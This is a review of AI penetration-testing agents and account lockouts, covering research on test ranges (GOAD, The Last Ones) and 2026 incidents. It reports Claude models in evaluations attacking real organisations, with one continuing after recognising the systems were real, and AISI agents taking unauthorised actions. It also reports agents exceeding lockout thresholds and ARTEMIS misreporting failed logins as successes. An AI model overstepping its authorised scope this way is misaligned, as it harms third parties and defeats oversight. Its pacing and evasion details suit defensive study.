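This design could easily cause lockouts. Happe and Cito (2026) note in *Cochise*, a later article about the software, that discarding the executor does not undo side effects in the target network. The executor's record of wrong guesses is lost, but the domain controller still counts them. If a second task involves guessing at the same accounts within the observation window, the executor will have information about the earlier failures only if the planner passes it on.

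The planner sometimes assigned the executor to crack a particular password hash without including the hash, so the executor had to search for it or capture it again. The planner could also omit how many failed guesses the agent had already made on an account, though Happe and Cito do not report this happening.

### Results of the six runs

Happe and Cito stopped each run after about two hours. They kept adding runs until two in a row produced no new accounts or leads, which happened after six runs. The agent took over at least one account in every run, with an average of 1.8 per run and five different accounts overall. The first version of the paper reports no takeover of a whole domain.

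About 36% of the agent's commands were invalid, often because GPT-4o left out a required option or used the wrong format. The executor usually read the error message and tried again. The average cost was $17.47 per account. Runs ended with an average of 6.5 promising leads that the agent had not followed up.

At least two of the successful methods avoid the lockout counter because they require no failed logins. In one, the agent found an account for which the domain controller would send anyone data encrypted with a key derived from the account's password, then worked out the password offline. In the other, it found a script in a shared folder that contained a user's password. The number of accounts the agent took over is therefore a poor measure of how well it could guess passwords under a lockout policy.

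### Password attacks

The agent attacked passwords in all six runs. Professional penetration testers sorted its tasks by MITRE technique and put 62 under Brute Force, more than under any other technique. The planner went through 274 rounds, so roughly 23% of its tasks were password attacks.

Not all of the 62 Brute Force tasks involved guessing passwords for live accounts. MITRE's Brute Force technique also includes offline cracking, and the paper's table counts the variants together, so it does not show how many tasks were cracking and how many were spraying.

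The paper's main text and appendix also differ on what the agent was allowed to do. The main text says that Happe and Cito told it not to use online brute force. The prompt in the appendix allows online guessing and spraying with lists that the agent makes itself, and forbids only the online use of a long public list of leaked passwords.

Happe and Cito explain the restriction by saying real attackers avoid online brute force because it is easy to detect and locks accounts. Many attackers do avoid it, but the Russian military intelligence unit's software had a brute-force mode.

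The prompt dated the network to 2022, and the planner suggested passwords that combined a season with that year. It also used the network's Game of Thrones theme to invent passwords for particular characters. The penetration testers whom Happe and Cito consulted informally thought this was valuable.

Well-chosen guesses matter more when a lockout policy allows only a few. Tailored guesses could also make a spray harder to detect, because detectors such as Entra ID's look for the same wrong password tried on many accounts. But GOAD's builders chose its passwords, so success there doesn't show how often the same guesses would work on real employees.

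### How the planner handled lockouts

The planner mentioned lockouts from early on. In one task, it told the executor to try a small set of common passwords on only some of the usernames, to avoid locking accounts.

Part of that reasoning was mistaken. If the executor tries three wrong passwords on each account, every account gets three failures, whether there are two accounts or twenty. Choosing fewer accounts limits how many could lock, but it doesn't make any one account less likely to lock.

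In one of the six runs, the planner split the list of suspected users into several shorter lists and sprayed them in turn, with other work in between. Careful human testers do something similar, and it could work if the gaps were long enough. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (Happe and Cito, 2026), a companion report for people who want to repeat the study, lists run lengths that average 116 minutes and 46 planner rounds, or about two and a half minutes per round. At that rate, with a 30-minute window, the planner would need to do about 12 other tasks before its earlier failures on an account expired. The paper does not give the length of the gaps.

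If the agent noticed that an account had locked, the planner commonly added a task to retry it later. Waiting is sensible, because an agent that kept guessing during the lockout might wrongly rule out the correct password. A 30-minute lockout would last a quarter of a two-hour run, so there was usually time to retry.

This also suggests that the agent locked some accounts, despite trying not to. Happe and Cito do not say how many accounts it locked or in how many runs.

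The planner also got stuck at least once in every run, giving the executor the same task more than five times in a row. Most of the paper's examples, such as trying to decode an encrypted password from a file, posed no risk of lockout. But if the task had been guessing the password of one live account, repeating it could have locked the account within minutes.

### The effect of the warning

Happe and Cito note that their prompt told the agent to avoid lockouts. Every prompt to both models began with the same scenario description, so both received that instruction at each step.

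The instruction gave a goal but did not mention a lockout threshold or an observation window, or suggest splitting the user list or spacing out the attempts. The planner worked out a method itself, so o1 evidently knew what causes a lockout and could use that knowledge when prompted. This doesn't show that it would have been as careful without the warning.

dos Santos's test provides some evidence about that. It included three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), which worked directly with the hacking tools and had little other support. Their instruction was to test the network comprehensively, and dos Santos quotes no warning about lockouts. Each model issued at least one command that "would have triggered an account lockout in production". Opus 4.8 made four spray attempts that exceeded the threshold.

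The same models also ran in NeuroSploit, a scaffold with built-in safety rules. NeuroSploit reads the domain's lockout policy before allowing any spraying, then permits one guess per round. In the Opus 4.8 test, it slowed the spray three times and never had to block it.

It would be easy to conclude that newer models still lock accounts unless something restrains them. That may be true, but the evidence is weak for several reasons:

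- NeuroSploit also gave the models detailed instructions for each type of attack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a warning or of the lockout rule.
- The tool appears to be dos Santos's own.
- The paper gives the number of unassisted runs per model as three in one place and nine in another.
- One of its tables credits the unassisted Opus 4.8 with "lockout-aware" spraying, although the text says that it exceeded the threshold four times.
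- If GOAD's threshold was 5, the excess guesses should have locked accounts during the test itself. dos Santos says only that they would have done so in production.

A better experiment would run the same model with the same scaffold and network, include the warning in half of the runs, and count the lockouts. Happe and Cito's prompt would suit this because the warning is a single line, which is easy to delete.

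### Counting lockouts in the released logs

Happe and Cito measured performance by counting accounts taken over and leads found, not lockouts. Neither the first version nor the companion report gives a total for lockouts.

A researcher should be able to count account lockouts by searching the logs released with the Cochise study for lockout messages. The published study has 30 runs, six for each of five configurations: o1 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o alone, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. The logs contain every command the agent ran, with its output and the time, so they should also show how many passwords the agent tried on each account and how far apart the attempts were.

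Such a count would need some care:

- A lockout usually becomes visible only on the next attempt. If an account locked on the agent's last guess, the logs might contain no sign of it.
- Guesses at usernames that do not exist cannot lock anything. In one run, the agent found that most of the supplied names did not exist in one of the three domains.
- Some of GOAD's servers allow guest access, and the prompt warns that any username and password will then appear to work. A wrong guess can therefore look like a successful login.
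- Some invalid commands never reached a real account, for example because a tool read several names as one.

The domain controllers' own lockout records would be more reliable. Happe and Cito advise rebuilding GOAD after every run because the agent's actions can damage it, so anyone repeating the study should save the lockout records first.

### Why lockouts make a test more realistic

Happe and Cito argue that a test network is less realistic if its builders switch off lockout for convenience. In their example, a password made of a season and a year might succeed, but adding an exclamation mark would cause an immediate error because of a strict lockout policy.

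The example is overstated, because any wrong password causes an error, with or without a lockout policy, and one failure locks an account only if the threshold is 1. But the broader argument is sound. When lockout is off, an agent can try both versions and thousands of others, losing only a little time on each wrong guess, but with a threshold of 5 it has to decide which four to try first. A test without lockout can therefore make an agent that guesses indiscriminately look as capable as one that chooses well.

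On the other hand, a test without lockout is realistic for organisations that have left their domains on the Windows default.

Even with lockout on, a lockout probably harms an attacker less in GOAD than it would in a real network. In the experiment, it mainly delayed the agent. No employees called a help desk, and no security team investigated. A lockout might also have interrupted the locked-out user's simulated traffic, which the agent could otherwise have exploited, but the paper does not discuss this. In their 2026 article on the software, Happe and Cito suggest that harder test networks could include active defenders.

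They also recommend setting up decoy accounts that look easy to spray, to detect agents like theirs early. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy, so a single failed attempt is suspicious. If the decoy is on the attacker's list of usernames, it could reveal a spray that stays far below the lockout threshold, even one that makes only one guess per account per day.

### Later tests on GOAD

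Newer models do much better on GOAD. In 2026 Happe and Cito ran a revised version of Cochise five times with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. Each model took over at least one of the three domains in every run, and all three in three of its five runs. Gemini compromised an average of about 16 accounts an hour and Opus about 38, compared with roughly one an hour for o1 with GPT-4o.

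An agent that controls a domain controller can copy the stored credentials of every user in the domain, so a single takeover adds many accounts. Those figures therefore do not mean that the new models guessed passwords 16 or 38 times as well. The article mentions that password attacks can lock accounts but reports no lockouts or numbers of guesses. It also does not give the prompt, so it is unclear whether these models received the same warning.

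Newer models may also know more about GOAD. Detailed walkthroughs of the network are public, and an agent that had learned the passwords from them in training could log in on the first try without causing a lockout. In the first study, Happe and Cito searched the logs for attacks that used information the agent had not yet discovered, and found none. The 2026 article does not mention a similar check.

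This improvement led the researchers to change the project's direction and turn to a paper on ethics. According to an interim report for netidee (2026), the Austrian programme that funds the project, tests by language models had become good enough to replace human testers instead of assisting them.

In netidee's *How We Got Here?* (2026), Happe still considered reliability an open problem, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail completely on the next. An agent that paces its guesses properly in nine runs but not in the tenth could still lock most of an organisation's accounts.

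GOAD also has so many other weaknesses that an attacker can take over the whole network without guessing a password. Sunkavally (2025), in *NodeZero® vs. GOAD*, describes how the security company Horizon3.ai tested its own automated tool, NodeZero, on a slightly hardened copy of the network. NodeZero started with no username or password and took over every domain and server in a little over 14 minutes. It obtained a list of users without logging in and found one user's password in that user's description. The tool can spray passwords but did not need to. Sunkavally does not describe it as a language-model agent.

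dos Santos reports the same outcome for nine models working through NeuroSploit. These included GPT-6 Astra, the fastest, and several Chinese models. All nine took the three domains, in 118 to 182 minutes. They began with a working low-privilege account, so they did not have to guess a password to get their first access. Such an account also makes it easier to look up the lockout policy, since an ordinary domain user can normally read it.

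The table summarises the tests and what each one reports about lockouts.

| Test on GOAD | Models or tool | Outcome | Reported about lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito, 2025, six runs | o1 with GPT-4o | Five different accounts | Spread out its guesses in one run; retried locked accounts later; no count |
| Sunkavally, 2025 | NodeZero | All three domains in 14 minutes | Did not need to spray |
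| Happe and Cito, 2026, five runs per model | Gemini 3 Flash; Claude Opus 4.7 | All three domains in three of five runs for each model | Nothing specific |
| dos Santos, 2026, with NeuroSploit | Nine models | All three domains in 118 to 182 minutes | Scaffold read the policy and limited the guessing |
| dos Santos, 2026, without NeuroSploit | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | More than 400 minutes at best | Each model issued at least one command that would have locked an account |

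Happe and Cito concluded in 2026 that targets as easy as GOAD leave little room to measure further progress. Researchers could still use GOAD to study lockouts if they fixed its other weaknesses, so that an agent had to guess a password to get in. They could then count the failed logins on each account and check whether the agent stopped before locking it.

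## Do test ranges set a lockout policy? The Last Ones and other AI evaluations

GOAD's accounts apparently lock after five failed logins, but a Windows domain on Microsoft's default settings never locks an account. Most ranges for testing AI agents may use those defaults, because a lockout slows a test down and somebody has to switch it on, but there is little evidence for this. The main public reports on two prominent tests from 2026 do not mention lockout, though their networks may still have had it.

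### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to measure how far AI agents can get in an attack without human help. It has about 20 computers in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the network contains an intentional attack path, meaning a series of weaknesses that its builders planted to lead to the goal.

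The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no username or password, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of steps required: exploring the network, exploiting software flaws, stealing credentials, moving from one computer to another and reverse-engineering software (working out how a program functions without its source code).

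Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

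Other models soon completed the attack too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. By August the best results were 6 and 7 out of 10, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had succeeded once in 10 attempts, according to CAISI.

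### Password guessing in The Last Ones

McFadyen and colleagues do not include password guessing in the kinds of steps they list. "Credential theft" usually means taking passwords, hashes or login tokens stored on a computer, although MITRE's catalogue groups guessing with other ways of obtaining credentials.

An agent may guess passwords even where other routes exist, as Cochise did on GOAD. The token budget in The Last Ones would do little to discourage this, because an agent that can run its own programs can write a short script that tries a thousand passwords, using hardly more tokens than a script that tries one. A lockout or a slow server would limit guessing much more.

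Neither AISI's posts on the results nor CAISI's assessment mentions a lockout policy or names the login system. AISI refers readers to a technical paper for a fuller description of the range, so the settings may be there or in the range's own files. The range may lock accounts, as many production networks do, because SpecterOps, the security company that designed and built ranges for AISI's research, advertises networks that replicate "production-like conditions" on its web page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*. But the builders may also have left a Windows domain on its defaults, which don't lock accounts.

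AISI states that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tooling, and that agents are not penalized for setting off security alerts. A range with no defenders and no alert penalties could still lock an account after five wrong passwords. An active defender is a person or program that watches the network and responds to an attack, whereas a lockout is an automatic rule that works when nobody is watching.

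### Other ranges

AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both of the OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The "stronger security controls" may well include lockout, but that phrase alone does not show that they do.

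Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network during the model's 12 successes, and that a mistake in the setup had given the model an early advantage. Such results can influence advice to real organisations. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

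The consultancy Booz Allen ran 18 American and Chinese models against what it calls a "live, defended Active Directory network". In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), it reports that four models gained full control of the domain, but only Claude Mythos did so from outside without a password. About two-thirds of the models reliably gained initial access without a password, but the report does not explain how, so readers cannot judge whether a lockout could have stopped them.

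It also doesn't mention a lockout policy. "Defended" seems to refer to the intrusion sensors and security logs that Booz Allen used to check what each model had done. It is unclear whether anyone blocked the attacks. Booz Allen also sells cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. But it could settle the lockout question without running the test again, by counting lockouts in the domain controllers' logs it collected, which normally record them.

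*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests agents with and without an opponent. One of its networks models a technology company with about 20 computers and an Active Directory domain. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker and, in some tests, also the defender. With no defender, the attacker won in both of the study's scenarios.

In the table, "not stated" means the sources named above for that range do not mention the item. It does not mean lockout was off. "Not established" means there is no finding either way.

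| Range | Login system | Lockout policy | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Zero Energy | Not established | Not established | No security team |
| Booz Allen's network | Active Directory | Not stated | Sensors and logs; any response not stated |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, company network | Active Directory | Not established | None in some tests, an AI agent in others |
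| GOAD | Active Directory | Set, with a threshold of 5 according to dos Santos | None |

GOAD is the only one of the five with a reported threshold, and its lockout is on. The claim that ranges usually leave lockout unset is therefore unproven. Microsoft's default makes the claim plausible for ranges with a Windows domain, but testing it would require checking the settings of many more ranges.

Reviews of the field do not supply the missing information about lockout. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 81 papers. Its main table records whether each system ran on a puzzle platform, in a simulated lab or against a live target, but has no column for lockout or defenders. For example, the table lists Incalmo, which uses a planning model and separate specialist agents to carry out the plan, as a simulated-lab test, a label that covers networks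 with and without lockout.

### Which results a missing policy could inflate

A missing lockout policy matters most when an agent gets in by making many guesses at a live account. Some tests are designed for this kind of attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes a challenge called colddbox, which targets a website running WordPress, a common publishing program, and lists password brute force among its techniques. A strict lockout would block that route unless the right password was among the first few guesses, so success by brute force is weak evidence of how an agent would do against accounts that lock.

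Suppose an agent quickly tries 20 passwords on one account and the 12th is correct. With a threshold of 0, the agent fails 11 times and then logs in. With a threshold of 5 and a 30-minute lockout, the fifth failure locks the account, and the server rejects the other 15 attempts, including the one with the correct password. The test would record a success under the first setting and a failure under the second, although the model and its guesses were the same.

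A patient agent could still succeed under the stricter setting. If the observation window is also 30 minutes, it can make four guesses, wait half an hour and continue. It would reach the 12th password at the end of the third round, after about an hour, and finish all 20 in about two hours. A lockout policy therefore tests an agent's pacing as well as its guessing.

The order of the guesses matters too. If the correct password is one of the first five, even the hasty agent gets in, because four failures do not lock the account. If the password were equally likely to be anywhere in the list of 20, the lockout would reduce the hasty agent's chance of success from 100% to 25%. The drop would be smaller for an agent that tried the most likely passwords first.

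In a range with a long chain of steps, one early password guess can affect much of the score. If an agent could get past step 8 of The Last Ones only by rapid guessing, every later step it completed would depend on the range having no lockout. AISI's posts do not describe such a case, but an average number of completed steps could not reveal one.

Many other routes would still work with lockout on. An agent that exploits a software flaw may not need to log in, and passwords found in files or cracked offline bypass the lockout counter, as they did in GOAD. The company network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* had several weaknesses of this kind. Some devices still had default passwords, and people had reused passwords across services. The domain controller stored passwords with reversible encryption, so an attacker who controlled it could recover them without guessing.

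An agent that tries a found password on 50 other accounts, in case it was reused, may cause a few failed logins, but a lockout threshold of 5 would usually allow such a small spray. However, if an agent has already locked an account by careless guessing, it may later find the right password and be unable to use it until the lockout ends. A lockout policy can therefore slow down an attack that doesn't ultimately depend on guessing.

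McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a question, so they removed the multiple-choice questions from one exam to stop a model from guessing until it found the right answer. An account that never locks likewise lets a model keep guessing passwords. McFadyen and colleagues also found that a test's rules, such as the number of submissions and the feedback after each one, can change the score considerably, and they recommend reporting those rules as part of the test's design. The same reasoning supports reporting the lockout threshold, observation window and lockout duration.

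Adding a single automatic defence can change a result completely. In PACEbench, a 2025 set of tests, every agent scored zero on tasks with a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests to a website (He et al.). Models have improved greatly since then, and a lockout blocks far fewer kinds of attack than such a filter does, but its effect on results could still be large.

### RAND's call for active defenders

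RAND, a US research organisation, called in June 2026 for tests in which defenders detect and counter the attack. Its researchers had previously given people a set of hacking challenges, with AI chatbots from 2025 to help, and most had struggled. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers concluded that tests against passive targets were becoming too easy to be useful. Such tests also leave out any help that AI gives to defenders.

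AISI had wanted more realistic defences for some time. Ghanem (2025) said in a February talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that the first thing to check was probably whether an agent could avoid a monitoring system. But good ranges are hard to build, partly because the people with the right skills are busy defending real networks. AISI wrote in 2026 that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the most capable models, and that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

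### The case for simpler ranges

Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with active defenders are more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Running a model without defenders can be cheap. A full 100-million-token attempt on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Human defenders would add far more to the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, so defenders would have had to watch for more than 63 hours to cover all 12 runs.

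Human defenders also make a test harder to repeat. They get tired and learn from one run to the next, so two models may not face equally good opposition. An AI defender costs less, but the result then depends on the defending model as well as the one being tested.

These objections hardly apply to lockout. Evaluators only have to choose three numbers to switch it on, and it needs no staff. The rule is the same in every run, as long as they reset the accounts in between. Lockout is probably one of the easiest to add of the defences that simple ranges lack.

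A better argument for leaving lockout off is that some tests aim to measure the upper limit of a model's ability. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters disabled, to find out the most they can do. If a model fails even when it can guess passwords without limit, it would probably fail with lockout on too. Permissive ranges were therefore informative when most models failed. The best models now succeed often, and a success is harder to interpret because it may have depended on the permissive conditions.

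An evaluator could run the same model with and without lockout, but ten attempts under each setting would be too few to detect a moderate effect. If the model succeeded six times without lockout and three times with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Counting the wrong passwords on each account in the existing logs would be more informative. If an agent never entered more than two or three wrong passwords on any account, a threshold of 5 would have changed nothing.

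Evaluators who add a lockout should also check that the range remains solvable. In a range like colddbox, where the intended route includes brute force, a strict lockout could block that route. In July 2026 AISI found that agents in 10 of 122 test runs had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks may make models more likely to break the rules, although some agents did so even with correct instructions. It is now adding checks that the intended route works.

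## AI agents trying passwords on live networks

A locked account on a live network can stop an employee from working, which isn't a risk on a test range, and the agent may know nothing about the lockout policy. Live networks should therefore provide better evidence than test ranges about whether agents trigger lockouts, but much less of it exists. Researchers have published one large experiment on a working network. Several attacks in 2026 also combined AI tools with weak or stolen passwords, but most public reports on them omit the number of guesses per account.

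### The ARTEMIS study

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared ten professional penetration testers with several AI agents on a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 devices in 12 subnets. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, identifies the university as Stanford. Lin and colleagues presented the study in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

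The researchers built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to up to eight sub-agents at a time. The better of its two versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

Lin and colleagues classed account lockouts as unsafe activity, along with service outages and permanent loss of data, and observed none "from any participant". "Participant" presumably covers the AI agents as well as the human testers here, because the statement follows a description of how the team monitored the agents. Elsewhere in the paper, the word usually means a human tester.

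The result is encouraging, but the agents worked under close supervision. A member of the research team watched every session and could end it by killing the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. The university's IT department knew about the test, had someone watching the network's logs, and approved flagged actions that it would otherwise have blocked.

It is also unclear whether the accounts could lock. The network used a Linux-based Kerberos system for logins and had few Windows machines, so Active Directory's lockout rules mostly did not apply. Lin and colleagues do not give a lockout threshold. The agents may have guessed carefully or hardly guessed at all, or the network may have had no lockout.

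The number of runs was also small. The agents Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and a third, Incalmo, stalled while exploring the network. That left five runs in the main comparison. One ended in under 20 minutes and two in under two hours. If agents locked an account in 45% of such runs, five runs without a lockout would still happen about 5% of the time.

The agents also had little need to guess, because each started with a working student-level account. The two versions of ARTEMIS together made 15 valid findings. Three involved management systems that accepted a factory-default password or none at all, and a fourth involved network devices with a default "community string", which works like a shared password. Trying a default password takes only a guess or two. Six of the professionals found default passwords on the same kind of server hardware. None of the listed findings involved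 an agent guessing a student's or employee's password.

ARTEMIS sometimes reported that a default password had worked when it had failed. The web server had sent the agent back to the login page with a code that normally means success. A person would have seen the login page and known that the password had failed, but ARTEMIS could not use a graphical browser. An agent that makes this mistake might also fail to recognise a lockout message. A separate ARTEMIS module tries to reproduce each finding, so a false report could lead to more failed logins on the same account.

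If two sub-agents running in parallel try passwords on one account, their combined failures may lock it even if each stays below the threshold. The risk is similar to the one in Cochise, where the executor lost its record of earlier guesses. Lin and colleagues do not report such a lockout.

### What the ARTEMIS agents were told

The paper's appendices show different instructions for the human testers and the agents, although according to Jones both received the same ones. The human testers had to avoid destructive actions and ask permission before doing anything more likely to cause harm than provide value. Under their prompt, the agents had to avoid exploits that would disrupt normal use of the network, but they could use "brute-force enumeration" and other high-volume techniques "within reason" if they monitored the impact. Incalmo and MAPTA received only the list of targets.

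Neither text mentions lockouts. The omission probably mattered little to the professionals, who would know that locking accounts disrupts a client's work. An agent had to infer that from the general warning about disruption. "Brute-force enumeration" may have meant searching for hidden web pages or other resources, but an agent could also have read it as permission to guess passwords.

In one respect this makes the ARTEMIS result stronger than the Cochise one, because Happe and Cito had explicitly told their agent to avoid lockouts. But Lin and colleagues do not report how many wrong passwords ARTEMIS tried on each account, so the comparison is worth little. Their phrase "no unsafe activity" would cover both an agent that made two guesses at each account and one that made 200 without locking any.

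### Anthropic's disclosure of July 2026

Three Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises, although nobody had planned a test on live systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found the incidents in six of them.

The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. When they came across real computers, they treated them as part of the exercise.

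Anthropic lists weak passwords among the techniques the models used but does not say which incident involved them. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the same company in four runs, probably exploited them, since Anthropic describes other methods for the other two models. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stole a security company's credentials. An unreleased research model read credentials from an exposed web page and exploited a database flaw.

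Anthropic does not report how many passwords Opus 4.7 tried or whether any account locked. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Employees would probably have complained about a wave of lockouts, so there may have been few or none. But lockouts could have gone unnoticed on accounts that nobody used every day. A very weak password might also have worked on the first guess, which would not have triggered a lockout.

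No login control is known to have stopped any of the models. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but continued the attack. The research model stopped on its own when it worked out that its target had no connection to the exercise. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

An agent that mistakes a live network for a simulated one may guess passwords as freely as it would in a simulation that never locks accounts, because it believes there is no real owner to lock out. A prompt that asks it to find a hidden file by any method also gives it no reason to hold back.

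The transcripts of the four Opus runs should contain every password the model tried. Anthropic held them back to protect the affected organisations and at first promised to release only one from the software-package incident. The company could publish the number of failed logins per account without identifying anyone.

### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports that the attackers scanned the internet for management pages and tried commonly reused credentials on devices that required no second factor, without exploiting any flaws in the firewalls.

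This AI-assisted operation is weak evidence about how agents guess passwords, because the login attempts apparently came from ordinary scripts. AWS describes attackers who ran the operation themselves and used AI services to write tools and draw up attack plans. A script does not change its pace when an account locks unless somebody has programmed it to.

AWS does not report how many firewalls the attackers tried, how many attempts they made on each, or how many accounts were locked. Without the number of firewalls tried, a success rate can't be calculated from the 600 break-ins. If the attackers tried only a few passwords per device, lockouts would have made little difference, because each firewall counts only its own failures and the attackers could move on to the next. Microsoft can compare failed passwords across Entra ID tenants, but separately owned firewalls have no shared login service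 that would allow this.

Once inside, the attackers had little need to guess passwords. The firewalls' configuration files contained recoverable passwords, and in some victims' networks the attackers copied the password hashes of the entire Active Directory domain. Windows accepts a hash in place of the password in some kinds of login, so an attacker can log in with a stolen one without any failed attempts. In at least one case, the domain administrator's password was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall.

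Better defences stopped the attackers elsewhere. Their notes record patched services and closed ports, and AWS found that they moved on to easier targets when they met resistance. AWS does not mention lockout among the obstacles. It found the AI-written attack plans on a server the attackers had left open to the public, so it may be able to tell whether the AI services advised staying below lockout thresholds.

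### A water utility in Mexico

The AI model had a larger role in a January 2026 break-in at a water utility serving the Monterrey area. The attacker, already inside the utility's office network, had asked Claude to explore it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude found a server connecting the office network to industrial equipment, researched the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of default passwords and others tailored to the utility. Claude then ran a large automated attack on the server's login page.

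All of the attempts failed. According to SecurityWeek, Claude had recommended password guessing as the best way in and directed two rounds of it before the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos, an industrial security company, found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial equipment.

Dragos calls this a password spray, but trying a long list of passwords on a login page with a single shared password is closer to brute force. Locking the page after five failures would have limited Claude to five guesses before the first lockout. A lockout would also have kept out staff who used the page to monitor the equipment, which could be dangerous at a water utility.

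Dragos' public summary doesn't give the number of attempts or the server's lockout settings. The attack may have failed because the password was not on the list, in which case a longer list might have worked, or because the server had stopped accepting any password.

The same attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* quotes the security company Gambit, which recovered more than 400 attack scripts, including some for spraying credentials. Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI executed. The number of password guesses could exceed the number of commands, because one command can start a whole script.

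### An agent that locked accounts

The Storm-0940 spray of October 2026 provides the clearest evidence about lockouts. According to Rojas, an AI agent framework called ARTEX carried out the attack. The spray involved 327 accounts and more than 151,000 failed attempts, an average of about 460 per account, far above Entra ID's default lockout threshold of 10.

Rojas reports that lockouts made up nearly 98% of the attempts, which fits that default well. If the first ten of 460 attempts on an account failed normally and the other 450 met a lockout, the share would be 97.8%. The match doesn't prove that the default applied, because Entra ID uses the same error code when it blocks a suspicious IP address.

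If lockouts explain the figure, only about 3,300 of the 151,000 attempts tested a password, and the rest were wasted. An agent that read the error messages and adjusted its behaviour could have stopped after the first few accounts locked. The totals do not show whether the agent or its operators chose this pace.

The headline refers to 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants and 2,900 tries a minute, but these figures may describe a different part of the operation from the password guessing. The 327 accounts could hardly be spread across 2,250 tenants, and 151,000 attempts at 2,900 a minute would take 52 minutes, whereas Rojas describes activity over four days. The article also mentions a stolen credential in a backup application and a breach through ConnectWise, a software supplier.

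### Credentials found instead of guessed

Other agent-run attacks in 2026 avoided lockout by not guessing passwords. Google's investigators described an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a group of agents there to search for credentials. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours and that it collected thousands of credentials belonging to others. The agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses without continuous human direction. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) also reports that the agents' traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked more legitimate.

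Google also found a server with a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 harvested secrets. Such checks would rarely lock an account, since testing each stolen password takes only one login attempt.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an earlier case in which attackers used language models to automate the search for credentials. They moved from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud environment in under 72 hours by abusing the trust between two connected services.

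Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers also used ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for secrets that applications use to log in. Agents then used those secrets to act inside the affected organisations. Logging in with a real secret produces no failed attempts, so this use of ARTEX doesn't trigger lockouts like the ones it apparently caused in October.

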